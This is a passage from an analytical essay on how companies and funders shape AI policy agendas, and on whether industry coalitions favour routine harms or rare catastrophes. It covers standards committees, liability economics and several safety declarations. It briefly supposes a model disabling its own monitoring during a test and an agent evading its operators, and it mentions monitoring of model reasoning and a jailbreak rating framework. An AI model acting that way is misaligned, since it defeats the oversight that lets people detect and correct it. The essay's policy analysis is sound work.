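Philanthropic networks do the same thing, though some of their critics think they push in the opposite direction. Two months before that story, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics said the network was steering Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. Some added that licensing rules aimed at catastrophe would protect the leading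 AI companies, several of which had ties to the foundation. Horizon says that it does not promote particular policies and that the host offices choose and direct their fellows.

Both sides could be right. If an office that already worries about catastrophic AI picks a fellow who shares the worry, the office has made its own choice, and the funder has still increased the work done on that risk. Hall and Deardorff's model works this way, and it applies equally to a fellow paid for by Microsoft. The news reports established who paid and where the fellows worked, but not what the offices would have done without them.

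Staff also move permanently between government and industry, often called the revolving door. A former official brings an employer contacts and an understanding of how an agency sets priorities. An official who hopes for an industry job may avoid raising subjects that would annoy a future employer, and a recruit from industry may bring the industry's view of which dangers are realistic. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which senators heard from experts. The aide's move may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but Microsoft was also one of the largest companies in the field and might have had two seats anyway.

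The experts disagreed about how much these moves mattered in early 2024. Two did not think the moves were a major issue yet. Others expected them to increase once rules existed, since companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules. An executive at an American advocacy group compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when most credible experts had some connection to the industry.

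### Funding research

Companies can influence science without asking anyone to falsify a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose interests and methods already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Those researchers publish more, win promotion and train students, so the literature shifts even though nobody has changed their mind.

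Suppose that 50 researchers study AI fraud and another 50 study loss of control over AI systems, and each publishes two papers a year. A company then funds 20 of the fraud researchers, who double their output. The fraud group now publishes 140 papers a year while the other group still publishes 100, so fraud's share of the papers rises from 50% to 58%. An official who judges a risk's importance by the number of papers about it will conclude that scientists have become more worried about fraud.

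Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe industrial distraction, in which a company funds sound research on other causes of a problem. Coca-Cola, for example, funded work on the link between inactivity and obesity. Facebook's researchers published a study arguing that users were more responsible for political polarisation than its algorithm. Most of this evidence comes from social media and older industries, so it shows more about what companies can do than about what AI developers have done.

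*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) is a case closer to AI policy. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for the report, and two of the ten members of the report's advisory group worked for Microsoft. The report treats the growing number of inconsistent AI rules and standards as the problem and greater compatibility between them as the remedy. Its authors declare no conflicts of interest and present the findings as their own. The findings may well be right, and small companies would benefit from simpler rules too. But inconsistent rules are a particular burden for companies that operate worldwide, and Google.org's money led to more work on that problem than there would otherwise have been.

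Computing power gives companies further influence. Academics who study large models often need to collaborate with a company to run their experiments, and an American think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that this favours research useful to whoever owns the infrastructure. Industry money can also pay for work on severe dangers. For example, the AI Safety Fund has supported tests of AI models' knowledge of viruses. Critics of the industry have funders too. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which studies corporate influence on AI policy, has funders including the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate.

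### Withholding and flooding

Officials can't act on a danger they don't know about. In five interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues that companies were using their information advantage, usually by withholding important facts about their systems or how they developed them. For example, OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, at a time when companies normally released certain data.

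A company can also avoid producing the information. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta staff alleged company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data on children's use of virtual reality, to avoid regulatory concerns. The staff also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta responded that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

Secrecy probably hides the risk of rare catastrophes from regulators more than it hides routine harms. Fraud victims complain to banks and the police, so officials will hear about fraud even if AI companies tell them nothing. But the warning signs of a catastrophe may appear only inside a laboratory. If a model tries to disable its own monitoring during a test and the developer keeps quiet, officials will have no record of it.

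Too much information can also change which risks regulators attend to. The law professor Wendy Wagner described how in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and a court may strike down the rule if they don't. But the law does little to discourage long or repetitive submissions. A well-funded group can therefore send thousands of pages at modest cost, and the agency has to read them. Charities that can't keep up drop out, leaving the agency with a record that consists mostly of the industry's concerns.

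There is little evidence so far of companies flooding regulators with comments in AI policy. Only one interviewee raised it with Wei and colleagues, citing the many industry comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That framework is voluntary guidance, so NIST was under much less legal pressure to answer every point than an agency writing a binding rule. Flooding may become more useful to companies if Congress gives a regulator power over frontier models.

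### Presenting a position as industry consensus

Governments often defer to industry consensus, but to reach consensus a coalition usually has to drop the subjects its members disagree on. Suppose six companies discuss ten risks and each objects to including a different one. If every member has a veto, the final document covers four risks. An official who reads it will see unanimous support for those four and no mention of the other six, even though five of the six companies were willing to include each omitted risk.

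The same process can hide disagreement about whether to regulate at all. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, although some large developers have publicly supported rules. An association may therefore be more hostile to regulation than some of its members are. Wei and colleagues add that many companies are less supportive in private than in public, so officials can't assume that a member's public statements reflect its real view.

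A consensus document is still useful to an official who knows how the coalition produced it. If the coalition also listed the subjects its members discussed but left out, even without naming who objected, the official would know what to look into next.

### Filling seats on a standards committee

The European AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, does the work. The committee's choices mainly affect how companies test for harms such as discrimination, because the most capable general-purpose models fall under a separate code of practice.

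A multinational can join the national standards body of every European country where it has a branch, and each body can send experts to JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an anonymous participant who described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions and seeming to form a consensus: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Companies also have an advantage when drafting begins. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said a text often starts as an empty page with an open call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the more easily the company can comply.

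CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for people who said they were involved. It found 143, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55% combined). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, while most European companies had one.

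This count was incomplete. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts attended one JTC 21 meeting, and people who advertise their committee work online may not be typical of the rest. The Commission, however, cites a questionnaire launched within JTC 21 in March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

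The two findings may conflict less than they seem. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had described themselves as independent, the corporate share would have fallen from 55% to 38%. The dispute therefore depends partly on whom the consultants represent. They don't have to declare their clients publicly, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

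Numbers are also an imperfect guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group drafting the standards on risk and quality management. ANEC, a consumer body, has experts in every working group, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work. The EU helps pay for their participation. Its grants for standards work on all subjects, not just AI, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation.

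Speeding up standards work can narrow participation again. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This was a sensible way to meet a deadline, but it favoured organisations that had the resources to attend meetings for several years.

To find out whether company experts changed which risks the standards cover, a researcher would need the successive drafts and a record of who proposed each change. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, arguing that the Commission should make affiliations and minutes public. The Commission replied that draft standards have no legal effect and that disclosing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman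 (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What interviews and press reports reveal

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 semi-structured interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with American civil society organisations and four with European or British ones. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked whether any were missing, then which mattered most in AI policy. Two team members independently coded the transcripts.

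| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings with officials | 13 |
| Influence through universities and think tanks | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Deference to the status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |
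| Procedural obstruction | 1 |

The table of channels probably raised some of these numbers, since recognising an item on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted. The researchers also found some experts through people they knew. The results are good evidence that informed outsiders regarded agenda-setting as important and could describe how it worked, but they don't show that agenda-setting was 15 times as common as flooding.

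Most interviewees thought that companies had not yet captured US AI policy. This is consistent with the high count for agenda-setting, because the United States had few AI policies to judge in early 2024. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, though public accusations of capture often focus on that. Some also worried that regulation would emphasise certain goals at the expense of others, which is the form of capture most relevant to whether regulators attend to routine or catastrophic risks.

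Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence, from lobbying to hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The team found 249 instances in total, but none in 11 of the Reuters articles. The most frequent argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

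The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but only 3% of the Reuters stories. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each one independently, and they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44, and none of the same patterns for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any labels they couldn't agree on, but another pair of readers might have reached quite a different total.

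A count of this kind can show which tactics and arguments reporters describe, and a larger one could show how that coverage changes. Neither measures how often companies use a tactic, because reporters rarely see private workshops or a committee's first draft. Standard-setting by consortia is one of the 27 patterns but not among the ten most common, perhaps because it is rare or because reporters seldom cover it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether the patterns affect regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion needs more support than the count provides.

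### Why officials need industry knowledge

Officials would often write worse rules if they kept companies out. Developers know how their models behave in tests, which safeguards fail and what a proposed requirement would cost, and outsiders can't reconstruct much of this. The Commission similarly argues that JTC 21 needs industry expertise to turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Many companies also want rules that work because, as one researcher told Wei and colleagues, bad regulation is bad for business.

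People who offer lawmakers useful knowledge often have their own interests to advance. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that served the company's goals. Excluding them would have meant losing the information, but the committee could separate it from the company's points only if it had its own experts or heard from someone else who understood the subject.

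Officials can also take advice on how to measure a danger while still choosing which dangers to measure. In the EU, the legislature set the requirements for high-risk systems before companies helped write the standards. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21, the committee drafting those standards, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of its drafts. This is a stronger check than many agencies have. It works less well when companies advise before a legislature has decided anything. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that this early stage may be the most important because it determines what a draft law looks like.

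Wei and colleagues suggest giving civil society better access at that stage and building technical expertise in government, though they acknowledge that consulting more people can slow policy down. For rare catastrophes, access alone may not be enough. A consumer group can check a company's claims about fraud against bank and police records, but outsiders can check a claim about whether a model could help make a biological weapon only if they can test the model.

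## Why would companies favour routine problems over rare catastrophes, or the reverse?

Companies have reasons to steer officials toward either routine problems or rare catastrophes. A routine problem costs them money every year, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. But one company's catastrophe could destroy its competitors' business, and some people who run AI companies think a catastrophe is fairly likely. A consortium may therefore care more about rare disasters than its members do separately, and still fail to take expensive steps to address them.

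### Why routine harms get attention

Companies hear about routine harms because customers complain and victims sue. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. A developer can change how its chatbot responds to people in distress and check within months whether fewer conversations go wrong. That gives staff a result to show their managers, which they usually wouldn't have if they had made a one-in-1,000 accident less likely.

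Customers also pay for some kinds of safety. A bank won't buy an assistant that gives out account details, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to bioterrorists, because most victims of an attack would be strangers. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces already encourage companies to take care over small risks and faulty products, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which is a reason for caution about the paper's recommendation of compulsory catastrophe insurance, but the point about customers doesn't depend on that recommendation.

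Some routine harms don't cost the developer money. Someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam may never learn which company's model produced the voice. A company could therefore neglect a common harm too, if the victims aren't its customers and can't trace the harm to it.

### The liability cap

The law can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but it can't take more than the company has. Lawyers call people or companies "judgment-proof" if they can't pay in full what a court says they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the effects of this limit. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000, since they lose everything either way.

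In Shavell's model, someone chooses how much care to take. Care costs *x* and reduces the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. If an accident causes a loss of *L*, the best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. Someone whose assets, *y*, are smaller than the loss, and who cares only about average outcomes, instead minimises *x + p(x)y*. They take more care as their assets grow, and none if they have very little to lose.

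Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $200 million a year and halves a risk. The company is worth $100 billion. Routine harm costs it $500 million a year. A catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year, and would cost society $1 trillion and wipe the company out.

| Risk | Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss | Saving from the safeguard | Worth $200m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine harm | One firm | $500m | $250m | Yes |
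| Catastrophe | Society | 0.1% × $1tn = $1bn | $500m | Yes |
| Catastrophe | One firm | 0.1% × $100bn = $100m | $50m | No |
| Catastrophe | Five firms, all ruined | 0.1% × $500bn = $500m | $250m | Yes |

The company buys the safeguard against routine harm and declines the one against catastrophe, although the second would save society twice as much. Its managers could make this choice even if they planned for the long term and agreed with everyone else about the probability and the damage.

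A negligence rule would strengthen the company's incentive, as Shavell points out, but in this example it would still be too weak. The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing, so the safeguard would save it the full $100 million instead of half.

The company also will not want to insure itself fully. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $1 billion a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the company would not have to bear if it were uninsured.

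The numbers in the table are invented, but the gap between damage and assets is realistic for the worst cases. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and no AI company could pay for an engineered pandemic on that scale. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds that nobody could sue over human extinction. For disasters like these, liability gives a company almost no reason to prefer a very bad outcome to an even worse one.

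A smaller disaster may not ruin the company. BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The accident hurt BP's reputation until at least 2017 but did not significantly affect its medium- and long-term stock market returns, according to Newswise's *2010 Deepwater Horizon accident did not harm BP's long-term stock market returns* (2022). If AI companies expect to recover as BP did, they will spend even less on prevention than the table implies.

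### When one accident harms every company

The last row of the table shows why companies might jointly buy a safeguard that none would buy alone. If one company's accident would ruin all five, the safeguard saves them $250 million in total and is worth buying. An accident could ruin all five if it made the public stop trusting the whole industry or led a government to shut it down.

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The founding chairman of the industry's own safety institute said that each company with a reactor licence was "a hostage of each other licensee".

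Barnett and King tested this shared-reputation argument on the American chemical industry in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured whether other chemical companies' share prices did worse than expected over the five days after each one. They excluded the much larger accident of December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

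An average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it. The loss became negligible after 1989, when the industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes and public outreach.

Companies in an industry may therefore have little shared reputation to protect until a disaster makes the public see them as a group, so their incentive to cooperate on prevention is weakest before the first catastrophe. The effect on other firms also has to be very large to change the decision in the example. If the accident ruins one firm and costs each of the other four a fraction *s* of its value, the joint saving is $50 million × (1 + 4*s*). The safeguard is worth $200 million only if *s* is at least 75%. Barnett and King measured far smaller losses, but these followed accidents that typically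 injured a few workers, so they are a poor guide to the losses after a catastrophe.

A consortium can also protect its members' reputations without making anything safer. Barnett and King found that the losses fell because accidents at Responsible Care members' plants now did less harm to other companies' share prices. They suggest this was because members were more open with the public, giving thousands of plant tours and working with local officials. Earlier studies had found that members did not cut their pollution faster than other companies.

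Suppose the five firms in the example could spend $50 million a year on publicity that halves the damage an accident at one firm does to the other four. Those four expect to lose $400 million a year between them, so the publicity would save them $200 million. But it would also reduce the five firms' total expected loss to $300 million. The safeguard, which prevents half of that loss, would then save them only $150 million, so they would no longer pay $200 million for it.

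King worries about the spread of such programmes because regulators may trust them too much, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. He argues that the programmes need credible sanctions, open information, third-party checks and outsiders who know enough to judge them.

### Free-riding, doubt and the veto

Even if five firms would gain from acting together, each may prefer to let the others pay. Suppose all five pose the same risk, each needs its own $200 million safeguard, and an accident at any of them would ruin them all. Each safeguard is then worth $50 million to every firm, including the one that spends $200 million on it. If every firm installs one, each gains $250 million and spends $200 million.

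A firm that drops out still gains $200 million from the other four safeguards and spends nothing. The remaining four each spend $200 million to gain $200 million, so they break even. If another firm leaves, the last three lose money and have a strong reason to stop. Barnett and King found a similar temptation in the chemical industry, where Responsible Care protected non-members' share prices as much as members'.

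The five could agree that nobody has to act unless everybody does. This removes the free ride, because a firm that refuses gets nothing. But it also gives each firm a veto, and they may disagree about the probability. At a cost of $200 million, the safeguard is worth buying under these conditions:

- for one firm acting alone, if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at least 0.4%;
- for five firms acting together, if it is at least 0.08%;
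- for society, if it is at least 0.04%.

If the probability of a catastrophe is between 0.04% and 0.08%, even a consortium that works perfectly will do less than society needs. A few years without a catastrophe won't settle the true probability, so firms may disagree about it. Suppose four firms believe it is 0.1% and one believes it is 0.05%. The sceptic values the five safeguards at $125 million, so it refuses to spend $200 million and the agreement fails. The other four would together gain $200 million if it joined, so they could pay it the missing $75 million, although antitrust law may make companies nervous about such payments.

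Formal consensus rules create a weaker version of this problem. The American National Standards Institute defines consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, so one objector can often delay a standard but not stop it. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured the delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. He compared standards with documents that went through the same publication process but had no formal endorsement, and so gave companies less to fight over.

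Between 1993 and 2003, each one-percentage-point rise in private-sector participation added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, adding about eight months. These standards were for making products work together, which most companies want in some form. Delays could be longer for safety standards, because a company that dislikes a proposed standard may be happy never to have one. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) shows that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve the outcome.

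A veto also weakens the standards that do pass. Suppose five AI companies would accept delays of at most zero, two, four, six and twelve weeks for safety tests before releasing a model. A majority would accept four weeks, but if all must agree, there will be no delay. An oil industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the standards proposed by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

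A veto can also favour work on catastrophes, because it favours whatever demands little of the least willing member. All five companies might fund research on engineered pandemics because it delays none of their products, while one of them blocks a standard on everyday fraud that would force it to redesign its voice software. A consortium can therefore discuss catastrophes often while requiring almost nothing of its members.

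#### Creating a shared stake by law

A government could give companies the common interest that reputation may not provide. Friedman proposes that if an AI company can't pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest, each in proportion to the risk it poses. The five firms in the example would then have $500 billion at stake even if the public blamed only one of them, and none could escape liability by leaving a consortium. They would also have a reason to watch one another.

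A company may take more risks if its rivals will help pay for the damage it causes. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that the rivals should pay only after the company at fault has used up its own money. The company then has as much incentive to avoid causing damage as it did before, though the five firms together could still cover only half of a $1 trillion loss.

Compulsory insurance is another option, but Shavell shows that it can make companies less careful. If insurers can see how careful a company is and set its premium accordingly, the company will take the right amount of care. If they can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any. Trout would prefer a specialised insurer, ideally one that the major developers own together, because it could learn enough about their models to judge them. Such an insurer would be a consortium with a direct interest in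 rare disasters.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers. A backstop would help victims but would not by itself make companies more careful, which is presumably why CSIS also wants independent organisations to verify the companies' safety.

### Rules that burden someone else

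Companies may also want officials to focus on catastrophes for reasons unrelated to preventing them. A rule about rare dangers can leave most current products unaffected. For example, a law might require developers to test each new frontier model for knowledge of biological weapons. That would cost a company that sells hiring software much less than a law requiring a person to review every automated rejection. If officials have time to write only one of the two laws, the company will prefer the first.

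Some companies may even want a costly rule if it costs their rivals more. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the American economist Bruce Yandle described reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and finding, to his surprise, that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing expensive ones. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*, Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

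The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this theory to AI. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but argues that large developers can use the advocates' concerns to win rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. It says large developers have a motive to do this because competition has been pushing down the price of AI models and new entrants have caught up with established companies.

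Whether a safety rule has this effect depends on which companies it covers. Suppose testing costs $50 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. If the rule applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the smaller company pays nothing, and the burden is heaviest for a rival just above the threshold, at about 10% of its revenue. A high threshold therefore protects start-ups but can still help the leaders against their closest challengers.

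The bootlegger's motive can apply to routine problems too. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology, such as deepfakes or targeted advertising, tend to entrench established companies. A large company could use an expensive rule on labelling AI-generated images in the same way as an expensive rule on biological weapons.

A rule that handicaps start-ups but also halves the chance of a catastrophe may be well worth having, and would then not count as regulatory capture. R Street therefore goes too far in saying that such a coalition has the same result as direct industry lobbying for favourable laws. The companies' motives are a reason to check whether a rule works and whether a less burdensome one would work as well.

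### Sincere fear

Some AI company leaders say they fear what they are building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, according to Friedman. A 10% chance spread evenly over an illustrative 20 years is about 0.5% a year. At that probability, the safeguard in the example saves a single firm about $260 million a year, so the firm would buy it on its own. A founder who expects to be among the victims also has a reason to buy it that doesn't depend on the company's assets.

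Competition can lead companies to press ahead with AI despite their fears. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has said that he held back on AI for years because he worried about where it would lead. He then decided that AI would be developed with or without him, and that he would rather take part. Friedman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer to slow down but none can trust its rivals to do the same.

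This is another reason a consortium may do better than its members alone. If half of the safeguard's $200 million cost is sales lost to faster rivals, a commitment that they all keep would cut the cost to $100 million. But the members would need a way to check on each other, and the commitment would do little about developers who never joined.

### Predictions

A consortium's publishing a lot about catastrophe is weak evidence of its motives, because concern for a shared reputation, sincere fear and a wish to burden rivals would all lead to the same papers. What companies pay for, oppose or do on their own is more informative.

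| Incentive | If it is strong, one should find | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Companies acting alone spend much more on routine harms than on catastrophes of equal expected cost | Similar spending on both |
| Shared reputation | The consortium gives catastrophe a larger share of its work than members do alone, and more after a serious accident | An accident at one company changes nothing at the others |
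| Image protection | Public concern falls but near misses stay as common as before | Near misses become rarer too |
| Veto | Members agree quickly on research and slowly, if ever, on limits that delay products | The consortium adopts a costly limit despite a member's objection |
| Free-riding | Costly commitments collapse unless nearly all major developers take part or someone can punish those who leave | Members keep paying while important rivals stay out |
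| Burdening rivals | Companies support rules that cost rivals more and oppose equally protective ones that cost themselves more | Companies support rules that fall mainly on themselves |
| Sincere fear | A company pays for safeguards before any disaster, even if its rivals don't | It drops them as soon as a rival gets ahead |

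## Which risks do AI coalitions put first?

The Frontier Model Forum works almost entirely on possible catastrophes, which suggests that commercial incentives do not push all AI coalitions mainly towards routine problems. The best-known safety benchmark for chatbots does focus largely on such problems, including fraud, bias and offensive output.

### What is on each agenda

The Frontier Model Forum had published 24 briefs, reports and research updates by the end of July 2026, and nine of them mention biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks in their titles. Most of the others are about methods, such as testing models, keeping them secure and deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. No title mentions bias, misinformation, mental health or jobs. Loss of control also gets less attention than misuse. The clearest example of work on loss of control is a brief on monitoring a model's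 written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

Titles are a rough guide to priorities, because a report on testing methods could apply to almost any risk. Cyber risk is also hard to classify, since it includes both stolen passwords and national blackouts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes separating the two by rating jailbreaks partly on how much dangerous capability they unlock.

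MLCommons released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It sorts hazardous requests into 12 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. Only the indiscriminate weapons category is mainly about catastrophe.

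This is partly because AILuminate sends a chatbot one request at a time and grades the reply. That format works well for detecting hate speech, but it can't show whether an AI agent would spend three days breaking into a network or try to evade its operators.

An overall grade can also hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose a benchmark weights 12 categories equally. One chatbot gives dangerous answers to 6% of weapons requests and never fails elsewhere, while another fails on 0.5% of requests in every category. Both have an overall failure rate of 0.5%, but the first is probably much more useful to a terrorist. AILuminate also reports results by category, but a buyer who looks only at the overall grade will miss this difference.

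The Partnership on AI has a broader agenda. Its programmes have covered synthetic media, fairness, AI's effects on workers and the safety of advanced models. In 2023 it advised developers to release their most capable models in stages, and in 2025 it published work on detecting failures in AI agents while they are running. It has no programme devoted to biological or nuclear risks.

#### The Paris call

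Governments and companies agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) singles out cyber misuse, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, and loss of control. It does not mention fraud, discrimination, misinformation or jobs. Developers promise to build ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training. The signatories also see value in sharing information about serious cyber and control incidents and other "material precursor signals of serious harm". If they share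 it, officials would get some of the evidence they now lack about rare catastrophes.

The commitments are weaker than the list of risks. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The call sets no shared limit on how much risk a model may pose. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

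Three of the Forum's six members signed the call, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. All six fund joint work on biological and cyber risks, so they agree on which dangers matter but not on what to commit to publicly. The same was true of governments. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that loss of control was a new security challenge, but Japan did not join the call, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026).

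#### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for AI at a Buckingham Palace reception hosted by King Charles III. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the principles came from a September meeting of AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland and further confidential discussions. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the launch.

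The principles cover work, education, the environment and the fair sharing of AI's benefits, and they ask developers to address "potential existential risks". They also propose international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, AI that replicates itself and attacks on critical systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Under the principles, only humans may decide to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty. Developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National.

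The companies helped draft the principles, but none formally signed them, and there is no enforcement or reporting requirement. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Amazon and Google did not sign the Paris call, but both took part in the launch of the principles. Companies may find it easier to support a long list of risks when it requires nothing specific of them, though two texts are too few to establish a pattern.

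| Agenda | Possible catastrophes | Routine harms and other social concerns | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum publications | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse; some work on control | Almost none | Bias, misinformation, mental health, jobs |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Indiscriminate weapons | Crime, self-harm, hate, privacy, bad advice and others | Loss of control, long-running agents, jobs |
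| Partnership on AI programmes | Safety of advanced models and agents | Synthetic media, unfairness, effects on workers | A programme on biological or nuclear risks |
| Paris call | Cyber and CBRN misuse, loss of control | None by name | Fraud, discrimination, misinformation, jobs |
| Dumfries House Principles | Bioweapons, self-replication, attacks on critical systems | Work, education, environment, fair sharing of benefits | Enforcement and reporting |

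These differences partly reflect what each body is for. Companies founded the Forum to work on frontier safety, so its agenda doesn't show what they would choose if one organisation covered every AI risk. The money and staff time each company gives each body would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish those figures.

### What the European code made compulsory

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a more direct comparison because companies and civil society groups commented on the same drafts. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code is a voluntary way to show that they have done so. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the Code between late 2024 and July 2025 and had to decide which risks every signatory must assess.

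| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
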